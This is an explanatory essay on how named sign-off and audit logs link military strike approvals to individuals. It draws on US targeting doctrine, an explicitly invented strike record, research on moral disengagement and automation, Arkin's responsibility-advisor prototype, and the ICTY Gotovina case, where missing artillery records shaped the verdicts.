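# Named sign-off, audit logs and individual identifiability in lethal decision chains

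## How an attack is approved and what gets recorded

A modern military rarely leaves the choice of a target to the person who fires. Before a bomb falls on a building, analysts gather evidence about it, planners pick the weapon, a lawyer gives advice and a commander approves the attack. Most of these people leave a record of their work in a file, chat, recording or software log. This sequence is a lethal decision chain, and two devices link it to individuals. *Named sign-off* is a rule that an identified person must approve an attack, with the approval stored under that person's name or a code that leads to it. An *audit log* is a time-stamped record of what people and systems did, what information they had and what they approved, which others can use later to reconstruct the decision. People dispute whether these devices improve decisions or only make it easier to assign blame, and the dispute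 depends on procedural details that rarely become public.

The United States publishes more of its procedure than most countries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle, from the commander's guidance to an assessment of the damage. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. US forces must follow the doctrine unless a commander judges that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise, so it shows how the process should run but isn't evidence of how it ran for any particular strike.

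### A planned strike

The process starts with the joint force commander, who directs all the services' units in an operation. The commander issues written guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and who may validate targets and approve the target list. This guidance matters to any later inquiry because it records who had that authority.

The air, land, maritime and other component commands then nominate targets. Their analysts assemble a target folder containing the location, images, intelligence reports and the reasoning that links an attack to the effect the commander wants. Other analysts vet the nomination to check whether the intelligence supports it. Validation is a further check on whether the attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). According to *Joint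 Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), the Joint Chiefs warned in a manual on developing targets that careless work could have "negative strategic repercussions".

Staff also check each nomination against two lists. The no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites, and the restricted list covers targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, a guide by the Washington watchdog group POGO, names seven lists used in targeting, from the first nominations to the final order of priority. An investigator who obtained the dated versions of these lists could work out when a target moved forward and which check it had passed.

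Weapons specialists match a bomb or missile to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. A briefing slide by Van Hoofstat (2018) on targets in Libya summarises the result for one target. It lists a target number, a description (a headquarters), a 500-pound bomb, the desired effect, the types of intelligence behind the nomination, and a collateral damage level of 5, the level at which staff must estimate casualties. The estimate is 250 by day and 12 by night, and the last line restricts the attack to night-time. A barracks on another slide is listed at level 2. An approver who works from a summary like this sees the conclusions but has to consult the underlying records for the evidence.

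A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout and sits on the coordination board that reviews candidate targets. But as POGO points out, the commander who validates a target is ultimately responsible for its legality. If staff record the lawyer's advice, they do so in board minutes and written legal reviews.

The joint force commander or a delegate then approves the prioritised list, and the component commands assign aircraft or other forces to it. The commander or delegate with the power to approve a particular attack is the *engagement authority*. Policy determines how senior that person must be. Some sensitive targets require approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, while someone much more junior can approve others. Drawing on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid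 Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force. The form of approval also varies, and one signature under a list of fifty targets leaves a much less detailed record than fifty signatures.

A tasking order sends the crew to the target. Controllers talk to them by radio and text chat, the aircraft's sensors record video, and operations staff enter the time, place and weapon in a strike log. Afterwards, analysts compare images to judge whether the weapon had its intended effect and whether the target needs another attack. Investigating whether civilians died is largely a separate job with its own files. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. A month later, Rose and Allam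 (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, wrote that the wider programme might be partly restored.

### An urgent strike

In an urgent strike, all of this happens within hours or minutes. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) teaches the process as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose a drone crew sees men loading a rocket launcher onto a truck. Analysts watching the video feed try to identify the launcher and fix its position, and somebody keeps the truck in view, because if they lose it they may have to identify it again. Operations staff check the surroundings against the no-strike list, quickly estimate civilian harm and ask the duty lawyer. The engagement authority, who may be in the same room or on the phone, approves or refuses, and a controller passes any clearance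 to the crew.

For an urgent strike, the doctrine requires the same general rigour about intelligence as for a planned target, but there may be no folder. The evidence is the video itself, the argument for attacking is spread across chat messages and spoken remarks, and the approval may be a single word over a headset. Discussions between the lawyer and commander go unrecorded unless someone records the room, so there can be hours of footage but almost no explanation of why the strike was approved.

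Software adds its own log to both kinds of strike. The US military uses Maven, a targeting platform from Palantir, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven can move possible targets into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, according to KTVZ. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn declaration by a senior Pentagon official that US forces, with the help of AI, hit 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is an average of about one every three minutes, although many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the target folders long before.

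Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a revision of the 2018 doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Under the existing procedure, a human operator initiates each action. Under the revision, AI could start some of the steps under a person's supervision, though a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The basic process seems to remain in place, because the Joint Targeting School was still teaching the six phases, vetting, validation, the civilian-harm estimate and the coordination board in August 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the revision changes what staff must record about an approval. It might need to, because when software starts a step, staff can name the supervisor who let it run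 but no human initiator.

### Events, approvals and reasons

People who call for "a record" of an attack may mean any of three things. The first is a log of system events, such as logins, files opened, messages delivered, camera footage and the moment of weapon release, which machines produce without the cooperation of the people it covers. The second is a recorded approval, which a person gives under their name at a stated time. The third is a written reason for that approval, in which the approver explains why the target was lawful and why the expected harm was acceptable.

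A military may hold a full night of video and still be unable to establish who approved the attack, if the approval was oral and the login belonged to a shared duty desk. It may also know who approved the attack but have no record of why. In planned strikes, the reason on file usually comes from someone other than the approver. Under the doctrine, the nominating command supplies the reasoning that links the target to the desired effect, and the commander approves what the staff have argued. An extensive file is therefore good evidence that someone had a reason for the attack, but it doesn't establish whether the approver shared that reason or had read it.

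### Who can learn the name

A name in a file has little effect until someone can read it. *Identifiability* is the degree to which a given audience can trace an act to one person, and it varies greatly between audiences. The unit mostly knows who acted, because people in the operations centre heard the voice or saw the login. Military investigators can get the name from the file if somebody orders an investigation. A court needs jurisdiction and a way to obtain records that the government has usually classified. Legislators can ask, and POGO urges Congress to do so, arguing that a mishandled targeting process has probably left a paper trail.

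The public learns the least about who approves attacks. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reported a Pentagon count of civilian deaths in 2025 that left out all deaths from the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Even a full count would not show who approved the strikes. Militaries can also deliberately keep an approver's name from the press while letting investigators find it, by recording a code in the log and keeping the key in a sealed register.

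*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish. Identifiability helps make it possible but does not create it. A colonel whose name is in a file that nobody will open is identifiable but hardly accountable. Conversely, a commander may have to answer for a strike even though nobody can establish which subordinate approved it.

*Felt responsibility* is a person's own sense of being responsible for a decision and its results, whether or not they are formally answerable. A drone operator whom no outsider will identify may feel it for years, while an officer who signs forty approvals a week may feel little about any one of them. Evidence about one of these conditions does not automatically apply to the others, so an experiment in which people expect to explain themselves to a superior is weak evidence about how having their names recorded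 in a database would affect them.

### One strike, fully recorded

The record below is invented. Its first entries follow the layout of Van Hoofstat's slide, and it is probably more complete than most real records. The target is a warehouse where a militia stores rockets, and the engagement authority is Colonel Marsh.

| Time | Trace | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–9 | Target folder | Target 31-0417-022, rocket store. Sources: imagery, intercepted calls. Desired effect: destroy the stock. A clinic 140 metres to the east is on the no-strike list; the warehouse is not. |
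| Day 10, 16:20 | Civilian-harm estimate | One 500-pound bomb. Expected civilian casualties: 9 by day, 0 by night. Night attack only. |
| Day 10, 17:05 | Legal review | Major Okafor finds a lawful military objective and has no objection if the night restriction holds. |
| Day 11, 11:00 | Target list | The joint force commander approves 46 targets, this one among them, and delegates engagement authority to Colonel Marsh. |
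| Day 12, 01:31 | Software log | Marsh's account opens the folder's summary page for 50 seconds. The estimate page stays closed. |
| Day 12, 01:38 | Drone video | A motorcycle stops at the loading door. Two people go in. |
| Day 12, 01:39 | Chat log | An analyst reports two unidentified people inside. The message reaches Marsh's screen. |
| Day 12, 01:42 | Approval | Marsh approves the attack under a personal login. |
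| Day 12, 01:42 | Written reason | "Valid military objective. Estimate within limits." |
| Day 12, 01:44 | Radio recording | The controller confirms the coordinates and clears the crew to release. |
| Day 12, 01:46 | Strike log | The crew releases one bomb, which hits the warehouse. |
| Day 13, 09:30 | Assessment | Warehouse destroyed, secondary explosions. Two bodies, status unknown. |

An investigator could learn from this record that Marsh approved the attack at 01:42, under authority that the joint force commander had delegated the day before. A lawyer had reviewed the target, and the crew kept to the night restriction and used the weapon on which the estimate was based. The investigator would also learn, though not from any signature, that three minutes before the approval an analyst had reported two people in a building for which the night estimate was zero.

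Those three minutes are hard to reconstruct from the log. The message reached the colonel's screen, but the log cannot show whether the colonel read it. Marsh may have watched the pair on the video and taken them for fighters, perhaps reasonably, or may have felt uneasy but let it go because the staff seemed sure. The entries would be the same if a phone call had distracted Marsh. The closed estimate page may indicate negligence, or Marsh may have already heard the figures at a briefing that afternoon. The written reason could be a considered judgment or the phrase that officers at that desk always type. The log also wouldn't show whether the analyst thought of objecting more strongly but kept quiet.

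Better design could close some of the gaps. The system might require a new estimate whenever people enter the building, or make the approver acknowledge each late message, and microphones could record the room. But an acknowledgement records only a click, and a longer statement of reasons is still the approver's own account, written with later readers in mind. Anyone reviewing the record would still have to infer what Marsh noticed, doubted or ignored.

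A similar gap can occur later in the chain. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about a fictional strike, software logs the evidence behind a man's risk score. An analyst has three minutes to review it, skips part of it and confirms the score. The system then generates a report, and command quickly signs off. The story doesn't suggest that the report mentions the skipped evidence, so the commander would be putting their name to an incomplete review.

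The decisive error may also have been made before any of the entries an investigator thinks to check. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to what appear to have been faulty historical data. If that is right, everything in the approver's folder may have looked in order, and investigators would learn more by tracing who failed to correct the data. The commentary holds that commanders, analysts and technicians must all answer for such a strike. A rule that records only the final approver's name would miss most of them.

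### Four views

Some argue that officers will examine the evidence more carefully if they must sign their names to an attack. Others consider this effect secondary because they think the law and the victims are owed a record that lets someone establish what happened and who decided it. Sceptics expect that people will write audit entries to protect themselves from a future investigator, and that blame will fall on whoever left the clearest trace. A fourth group would withhold the names of those who approve attacks and those who fire from some or all audiences, mainly to protect them and their families from reprisal.

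## The case that a named approver decides more carefully

The case for naming the approver begins with the worry that a weapon's interface can let users distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that the interface's screens, symbols and automated recommendations can act as a *moral buffer*. An officer using such an interface has the authority to approve an attack and knows that people will die, but may still feel that the machine made the decision. Cummings imagines the excuse "I was only following the recommendations of the automation."

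Distance is one source of the buffer. Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the victim was in sight, 70% of the volunteers refused, compared with 35% when the victim was out of sight. The look of the interface may matter too. One military planning tool had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which Cummings thought could make users feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. Users may also treat the computer as an agent. In interviews, 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. None of this evidence comes from officers approving targets, and Cummings presents the buffer only as a possibility.

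The buffer may grow as the software improves. Cummings's example is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it before making their own decisions. But its recommendations have been consistently accurate, so overworked staff could come to treat them as the default, and a doctor could then say that the computer had decided to end life support. Targeting software with a good record might have the same effect on an approver.

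### Displaced and diffused responsibility

The psychology behind this excuse comes largely from Albert Bandura of Stanford University. Bandura argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) that people refrain from cruelty partly because they expect to condemn themselves for it, and that they can switch off this self-censure in various ways.

People *displace* responsibility when they attribute their own act to an authority. Milgram's experimenter made this easy by telling the volunteers that he took full responsibility. Bandura pointed out that superiors in real organisations rarely accept responsibility so openly. They hint, avoid asking questions with incriminating answers, and leave no clear authorisation for an investigator to find. Named sign-off would make this evasion harder, because the superior would have to approve the attack under their own name or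 refuse it.

Bandura also distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A person can work hard to satisfy a commander while feeling no responsibility for the people harmed. Tidy folders and punctual reviews in a targeting cell are therefore poor evidence that anyone feels responsible for the deaths.

People *diffuse* responsibility when they share an act so widely that each person's part seems small. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let supervisors punish a group of problem solvers for poor performance with electric shocks that, unknown to the supervisors, nobody received. Some supervisors set the strength of the shocks individually and others set it jointly. Those who shared the decision chose stronger shocks, especially when the experimenters had described the recipients in dehumanising terms. This supports having one person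 decide, but it is weaker evidence for requiring a signature, because an individual decision can still be anonymous.

Everyone involved in a planned strike, from the analyst to the crew, can say that they only did their part and that somebody else decided. Bandura thought moral disengagement was easiest for intermediaries, who neither take the decision nor see the harm. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) applied the theory to American drone strikes, where he thought lower officials passed decisions upwards and officials decided in groups so that nobody felt personally responsible. But he also complained that secrecy hid how officials made these decisions, so this part of the argument is mostly inferred from the theory. Cummings suggested that people can also offload responsibility onto software, as if it were another member of the group.

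Some evidence from drone crews suggests the opposite. For *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) interviewed 72 members of the British Reaper drone community and watched missile strikes live. Crews regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians, even when this left friendly soldiers under fire. Some described watching a man with his family for weeks before killing him. In *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017) replied that people can be morally committed to a mission while disengaging from the killing it requires.

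Lee's interviews suggest that physical distance alone doesn't create a buffer. They also fit the case for naming, since the pilot of a Reaper is ultimately responsible for the final decision to shoot. However, the crews worked under a policy of zero civilian casualties and could see their victims in detail, so nobody can tell how much of their restraint came from the pilot's personal responsibility. Bandura cited evidence that even a strong sense of responsibility restrains people only weakly when they cannot see the harm. The buffer therefore seems more likely to affect a commander reading a summary page than a crew watching the video.

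### From a name to care

If naming the approver works, it probably works through a sequence of effects, and researchers could test each one separately.

| Step | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A name before the act | Approvers know, before they decide, that the approval will carry their name. | Approvers cannot say which of their actions the system logs under their name. |
| An expected question | They expect that someone may ask them to justify it. | They believe that nobody reads the file unless a strike makes the news. |
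| More thought | This expectation makes them think harder. | Named and unnamed approvers spend the same time and open the same pages. |
| A search for contrary facts | They use the extra effort to look for reasons not to attack. | Named approvers read more, but only material that supports the nomination. |
| Ownership | They feel that the decision is theirs. | They still say that the staff, the lawyer or the software decided. |

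Colonel Marsh is the invented officer who approved the night attack on the rocket warehouse. If the sequence had worked, Marsh would have expected to be questioned about the approval, opened the civilian-harm estimate, noticed that it assumed an empty building and asked who the two people on the motorcycle were. Marsh's name was on the approval, but the log contains no sign that it had any of these effects.

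The claim that a named approver will search for contrary facts is perhaps the most doubtful step, because someone who expects questions may put the extra effort into preparing answers instead. However, Cummings cites a flight-simulation experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors caused by trusting the automation.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue more directly that being named makes a person more careful. They imagine robots so autonomous that nobody could fairly be blamed for what they do, and propose that a president or general accept the blame in advance by signing a "blank check". They argue that a commander facing punishment for the robots' misbehaviour would work hard to prevent it, and would refuse to deploy the robots if in doubt. They acknowledge that this assumes a reasonably rational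 commander, and suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign.

Their argument relies on self-interest, so it could apply even to a commander who felt nothing about the deaths. In Bandura's theory, people who regard an act as their own hold back because they expect to condemn themselves, even if no one else ever finds out. A signature might make an approver more careful for either reason, but evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

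Supporters of this view also disagree about how many people should be named. Cummings recommends designing systems so that as few people as possible take part in a decision, because people make less effort when they work collectively. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, spread responsibility more widely, to those who write a robot's rules of engagement, those who translate them into code and those who authorise the mission. The two positions are compatible if each person signs for a separate decision, but having several people sign the same approval might recreate the diffusion of responsibility that signing was supposed to prevent.

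### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology turned the idea into a partly working prototype. It is part of a larger design for an armed robot, in which software called the *ethical governor* blocks any shot that breaks its rules. The rules include prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which define the targets the robot must attack on a given mission. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the obligations authorise it to kill.

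Before a mission, the *responsibility advisor* takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which a server checks.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already screened.
3. The screen presents the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time. The operator must accept each one to continue, and then sees related cases from the news with the applicable law.
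4. The operator reviews and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

This acceptance of responsibility also has a technical function. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, presents the governor's algorithm, which runs only while the robot has authorisation for lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.

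A single operator can immediately cancel a shot that the governor permits, without first reading an explanation. Forcing a shot that the governor forbids requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The screen shows each prohibition that the shot would violate and the reasoning behind it, and the operator must check off each one. The system then logs the override and notifies legal counsel and higher authorities, including international ones. Arkin and colleagues expected the prospect of this immediate report to make an operator consider the override carefully. They also thought it might be wiser to leave out the power to force a shot.

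In their only completed test, a modest one, an experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios based on real events. One was a gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery, where the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on such targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other drew on footage of an Apache helicopter crew who had orders to kill a wounded man. The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen, but it did not measure whether the text changed anyone's decision. The team said further experiments on that question were under way.

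Some critics think the design misses the harder problems. Champagne and Tonkens object that it keeps humans responsible only by limiting the robot's freedom, which leaves open who is responsible for a fully autonomous one. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the governor overlooks a conflict of interest for whoever designs or operates the robot. That conflict matters for sign-off too, because the operator who has to accept the prohibitions usually also wants the mission to succeed.

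### Owning a killing and checking it

Part of the case for a named approver is managerial, because a careful approver catches mistakes such as an outdated estimate or a misidentified truck. Another part is moral. On this view, some person ought to own a decision to kill, whether or not doing so improves the decision. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish three human roles that a signature tends to combine. A "fail-safe actor" catches the machine's errors, an "accountability attractor" answers for the result, and a "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent makes the decision.

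If software became better than any colonel at checking targets, the managerial reason for a human signature would largely disappear, but the moral reason would remain. Likewise, if an anonymous second reviewer caught more errors than a named approver, a manager might drop the name, while someone who wanted one person to be answerable for each killing would keep it.

A chapter from a US defence institute makes the moral argument most plainly. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) warns that AI can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". Filler argues that even justified killing leaves a moral burden on the person who ordered it, and that guilt and hesitation are signs that this person takes the burden seriously. Logs cannot supply that seriousness, and Filler treats traceability, the ability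 to reconstruct how a system reached its output, as evidence for holding a commander to account, not a substitute for it.

Filler also makes the empirical claim that this burden restrains violence. It may, but an officer who feels it strongly might equally hesitate over a lawful attack that would have protected others. Filler accepts that restraint can do harm too, and argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system and foreseeably kills more civilians also has dirty hands.

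### When the signature becomes a ritual

Signing off many times a night can become a habit for an officer. Filler worries that targeting systems reduce ethical deliberation to confirming a prompt on a screen, and the advisor's "next" button encourages this. Time pressure makes the problem worse, as in Cummings's account of US Patriot missile batteries shooting down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and recording their names would probably not have made them decide more carefully.

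Supporters can reply that designers can require reasons as well as a click. Filler argues that commanders who cannot explain when, why and under what conditions a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Arkin's advisor falls short of this standard because the operator only has to accept and give a name, while the software provides the explanations. A stricter design would make the operator write them. In Marsh's case, the approval button could have stayed locked until the colonel had written who was in the warehouse, or that nobody knew, and why the estimate of zero deaths still held. A tamper-evident recorder could stop anyone from rewriting the answer afterwards.

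Written reasons can also become a formality. Marsh's entry, "Valid military objective. Estimate within limits", would fit almost any target, and staff or software could draft longer versions of it. Reviewers could check for this by removing the target numbers from a batch of reasons and seeing whether anyone can match each one to its folder. If nobody can, the approvers are probably not examining each target, or at least not writing down what they found.

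Writing reasons also takes time, which an urgent strike may not allow. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes moving human responsibility from individual strikes to earlier decisions, in which commanders select certified systems and designate where and when these may operate with a given degree of autonomy. Filler likewise accepts that a commander who sets clear limits in advance delegates the execution but keeps the responsibility. A commander who signs for an area has time to write proper reasons, but the signature then covers people the commander will never see on a screen. On Bandura's account, harm restrains people less the further they are from the result.

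## The case that records are owed to the law and to victims

A record of an attack might be worth keeping even if it never made an approver more careful. If Colonel Marsh, in the invented warehouse strike, never thought about the log, an investigator would still need it to work out what Marsh knew at 01:42, and the families of the two people who went inside would still want to know why they died. This argument for records starts from the law of war rather than Bandura's psychology. The law gives commanders duties that are hard to carry out without a record, and harder still for anyone else to check.

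### Duties that presuppose a record

Several of these duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states. Article 57, on precautions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to hold back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual alongside the duty to verify.

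To judge whether someone met their duties under Article 57, a court has to ask what that person knew, what else they could have checked and how much time they had. But the article does not mention records, so a commander could obey it fully and write nothing down, and everyone else would have to take the commander's word for it.

Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do what they feasibly could to stop or punish it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches, report them and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Similarly, Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under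 their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or refer them for investigation. Lawyers call this liability *command responsibility*.

A commander of several thousand people can hardly do any of this without written reports. The two treaties may treat an uninformed commander differently. Article 86 refers to information that the superior had, so a commander who received no reports might escape liability. The words "should have known" in Article 28 seem to cover commanders who deliberately avoided asking.

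Some officers already derive record-keeping from Articles 86 and 87. On that basis, an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes that units file a review after strikes that an AI system recommended. The review would record the model used, its stated confidence, the checks that people made and any doubts about the training data. The article acknowledges that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for such strikes.

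The duty to investigate suspected violations is similarly vague. Among the problems listed in a presentation of the Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019) are obligations that are only implicit, a lack of detailed standards and disagreement over when an administrative inquiry is enough and when a criminal one is needed. The academy worked on the guidelines for five years, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined in 2017. According to the ICRC's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL*, the 16 guidelines start with recording information and identifying incidents that need investigating, then cover the design of investigative bodies. Starting with recording is sensible, because a strike can't be filmed after a complaint arrives. But the guidelines are non-binding, according to Global Military Justice Reform's *Investigating LOAC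 violations* (2019). The claim that the law requires records is therefore mostly an inference. It seems strong for large forces that run strikes from an operations centre, but weaker for a patrol under fire.

### Proving what an approver knew

A log is most useful as evidence of knowledge. To show that an approver should have called off an attack, an investigator has to establish that a warning existed and that it reached the approver early enough to act on. Marsh's log covers all of this. Even without proof that Marsh read the analyst's message, it might be enough to show that Marsh should have known about the people inside, which is often easier to prove.

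The same entries could clear an officer. If the analyst had reported two armed men carrying rockets, or if the message had arrived at 01:47, after the bomb, the log would support Marsh against anyone who judged the decision by the deaths it caused. Intent is harder to establish because it is seldom written down, but a list of coordinates shows what the crews were told to hit, and many such lists may show a pattern.

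Dated warnings may matter just as much for people who never approve a strike. Woodcock and Dorsey discuss the Minab school strike, a case in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst says colleagues routinely warned their seniors that target records had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. If those warnings survive with dates and recipients, they are evidence about which officials should have known that the data could lead to an attack on a school. They might also help the officer who approved the strike, if nobody passed them on. Woodcock and Dorsey expect it to get harder to trace who knew about such problems as AI systems multiply the routes by which information reaches a commander.

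### The search for Gotovina's artillery records

The prosecution of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina depended on this kind of evidence, and much of it was missing. In August 1995, Croatian forces launched Operation Storm against the Krajina, a region that Serb forces had held for years. Gotovina commanded the Split Military District. On 2 August he ordered his artillery to strike the enemy's front line, command posts and firing positions, and to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". The order could mean shelling the towns themselves or shelling the military targets inside them.

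Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague, argued that the gunners had shelled the towns indiscriminately as part of a plan to drive out the Serb population. Target lists, firing reports and the gunners' maps would have been the obvious way to test this. Prosecutors asked Croatia for them in May 2007, and in June 2008 they asked the judges to order Croatia to release them. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, the prosecution listed 370 missing military papers, including 158 artillery documents, and alleged that Croatian intelligence had helped to hide them. The defence replied that the prosecutors already had at least fifty of the artillery documents.

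The judges told Croatia to widen its search, and Croatia filed eighteen reports on its efforts. Nearly all the missing special police papers turned up, but many of the artillery papers did not. IWPR reported that Croatia maintained officers had never produced a large part of them.

The ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for an Order Pursuant to Rule 54 bis* (2010) reviews the explanations for each document. The commander of one rocket group implied that he had reported by phone. Another said he kept the important facts in a notebook and passed them on at evening briefings. According to the prosecution, a third could not remember commanding his group, even after investigators showed him reports with his signature, and said he would answer selectively because some details could harm "the Generals". One working map had burned, according to a soldier, and another had last gone to an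 officer who had since died. One officer said he had written "for court or for history" on the back of a map, but in 2010 the lawyers were still unsure which map he meant.

In July 2010, after two years of litigation, the judges refused to order Croatia to hand over the remaining papers. The tribunal's rules required prosecutors only to make a reasonable effort to show that a document existed, not to prove it. But the judges saw no use in an order unless they could be sufficiently certain that someone had created the document, that it still existed and that Croatia could find it. They doubted that some of the papers had ever been created, and that others still existed or could be found. They also thought the Croatian army had probably used more target data than the court had seen.

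### Two hundred metres

The trial judges therefore had to infer the gunners' aim largely from where the shells had landed. They had some target lists and reports, and testimony from Gotovina's artillery chief, Marko Rajčić, about what he had meant to hit. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Ivan Čermak, Mladen Markač* (2011), they accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres of an identified target had been aimed at it, and treated shells that fell further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Of at least 900 projectiles fired at Knin, at least 50 landed 300 to 700 metres from any identified target, including near the hospital and the cemetery. The judges thought these were too many, too far off and too widely scattered to be errors. They also relied on the wording of the order, two reports of firing at Knin in general, and witnesses who had been in the town.

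Gaps in the records affected this reasoning in favour of the accused in Benkovac and against them in Knin. For Benkovac, the judges had no target lists made for the operation and no reports from the units that fired. Shells had hit the firemen's hall, at least 500 metres from any target Rajčić named. But the hall was on an older list and contained defence offices, so the judges accepted that it might have been targeted in good faith, as they had no better evidence of what the gunners were aiming at. In Knin, the surviving orders and reports did not mention artillery observers. The judges took this as a reason to doubt that the gunners could have seen and fired at passing military vehicles. Firing at such vehicles would have been a lawful explanation for some of the distant shells.

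An absent entry is evidence only if the people keeping the record would normally have made it. The judges had little basis for assuming this about Knin, because the ICTY (2011) acknowledged in the summary read out in court that it might not have received all the artillery documents from the time. It still convicted Gotovina and the special police commander Mladen Markač, sentencing them to 24 and 18 years respectively, and acquitted a third general, Ivan Čermak.

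After the conviction, the defence looked for the same papers. SENSE's *Gotovina Seeks 'Artillery Logs' from UN* reported that Gotovina's lawyers now expected them to show that the artillery had shelled only military targets. A Russian colonel serving as a UN observer had found some of the documents in an abandoned Croatian command post in September 1995. He gave them to his British superior, who passed them to another Russian officer, and then they disappeared. The defence had also been searching for the files of the European Community's monitors in Knin. IWPR's *Court Hears Operation Storm Documents Missing* quoted one of the lawyers as saying that all the documents that "would assess the shelling of Knin" were gone.

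### The reversal

In November 2012 the appeals judges quashed all the convictions by three votes to two. The ICTY (2012) found that nothing in the evidence indicated the 200-metre margin the trial judges had used. A Dutch artillery expert had testified to errors of 18 to 60 metres for each of several factors, such as wind, but for a different gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. The Croatian guns had fired on Knin from 25 kilometres or more. Rajčić put the error in distance at 70 to 75 metres, and a Canadian officer said that a first shot within 400 metres would be acceptable. The trial judges had adopted none of these figures and hadn't explained their own, which they applied to all four towns although the range varied by several kilometres.

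The two dissenting judges disagreed with what the majority did next. Without a reliable margin of error, the majority could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. It also held that some of the shells in Knin might have been meant for moving vehicles, since Croatian troops had watched the town through binoculars before the attack and one shell had hit a police car. The defence claimed that a margin of 400 metres would leave only 13 impacts unexplained, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The surviving artillery reports could not settle the question, because some were incomplete and others were in code. Having rejected the finding of unlawful shelling, the majority concluded that it also had to reject the finding of a criminal plan, on which every conviction depended.

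The missing records hurt both sides. Prosecutors had to infer the gunners' intent from craters. Gotovina spent nineteen months under a 24-year sentence without the papers that his lawyers said would clear him. The Serbs who had fled the towns got two contradictory judgments, and the final one found only that the evidence could not prove the shelling unlawful.

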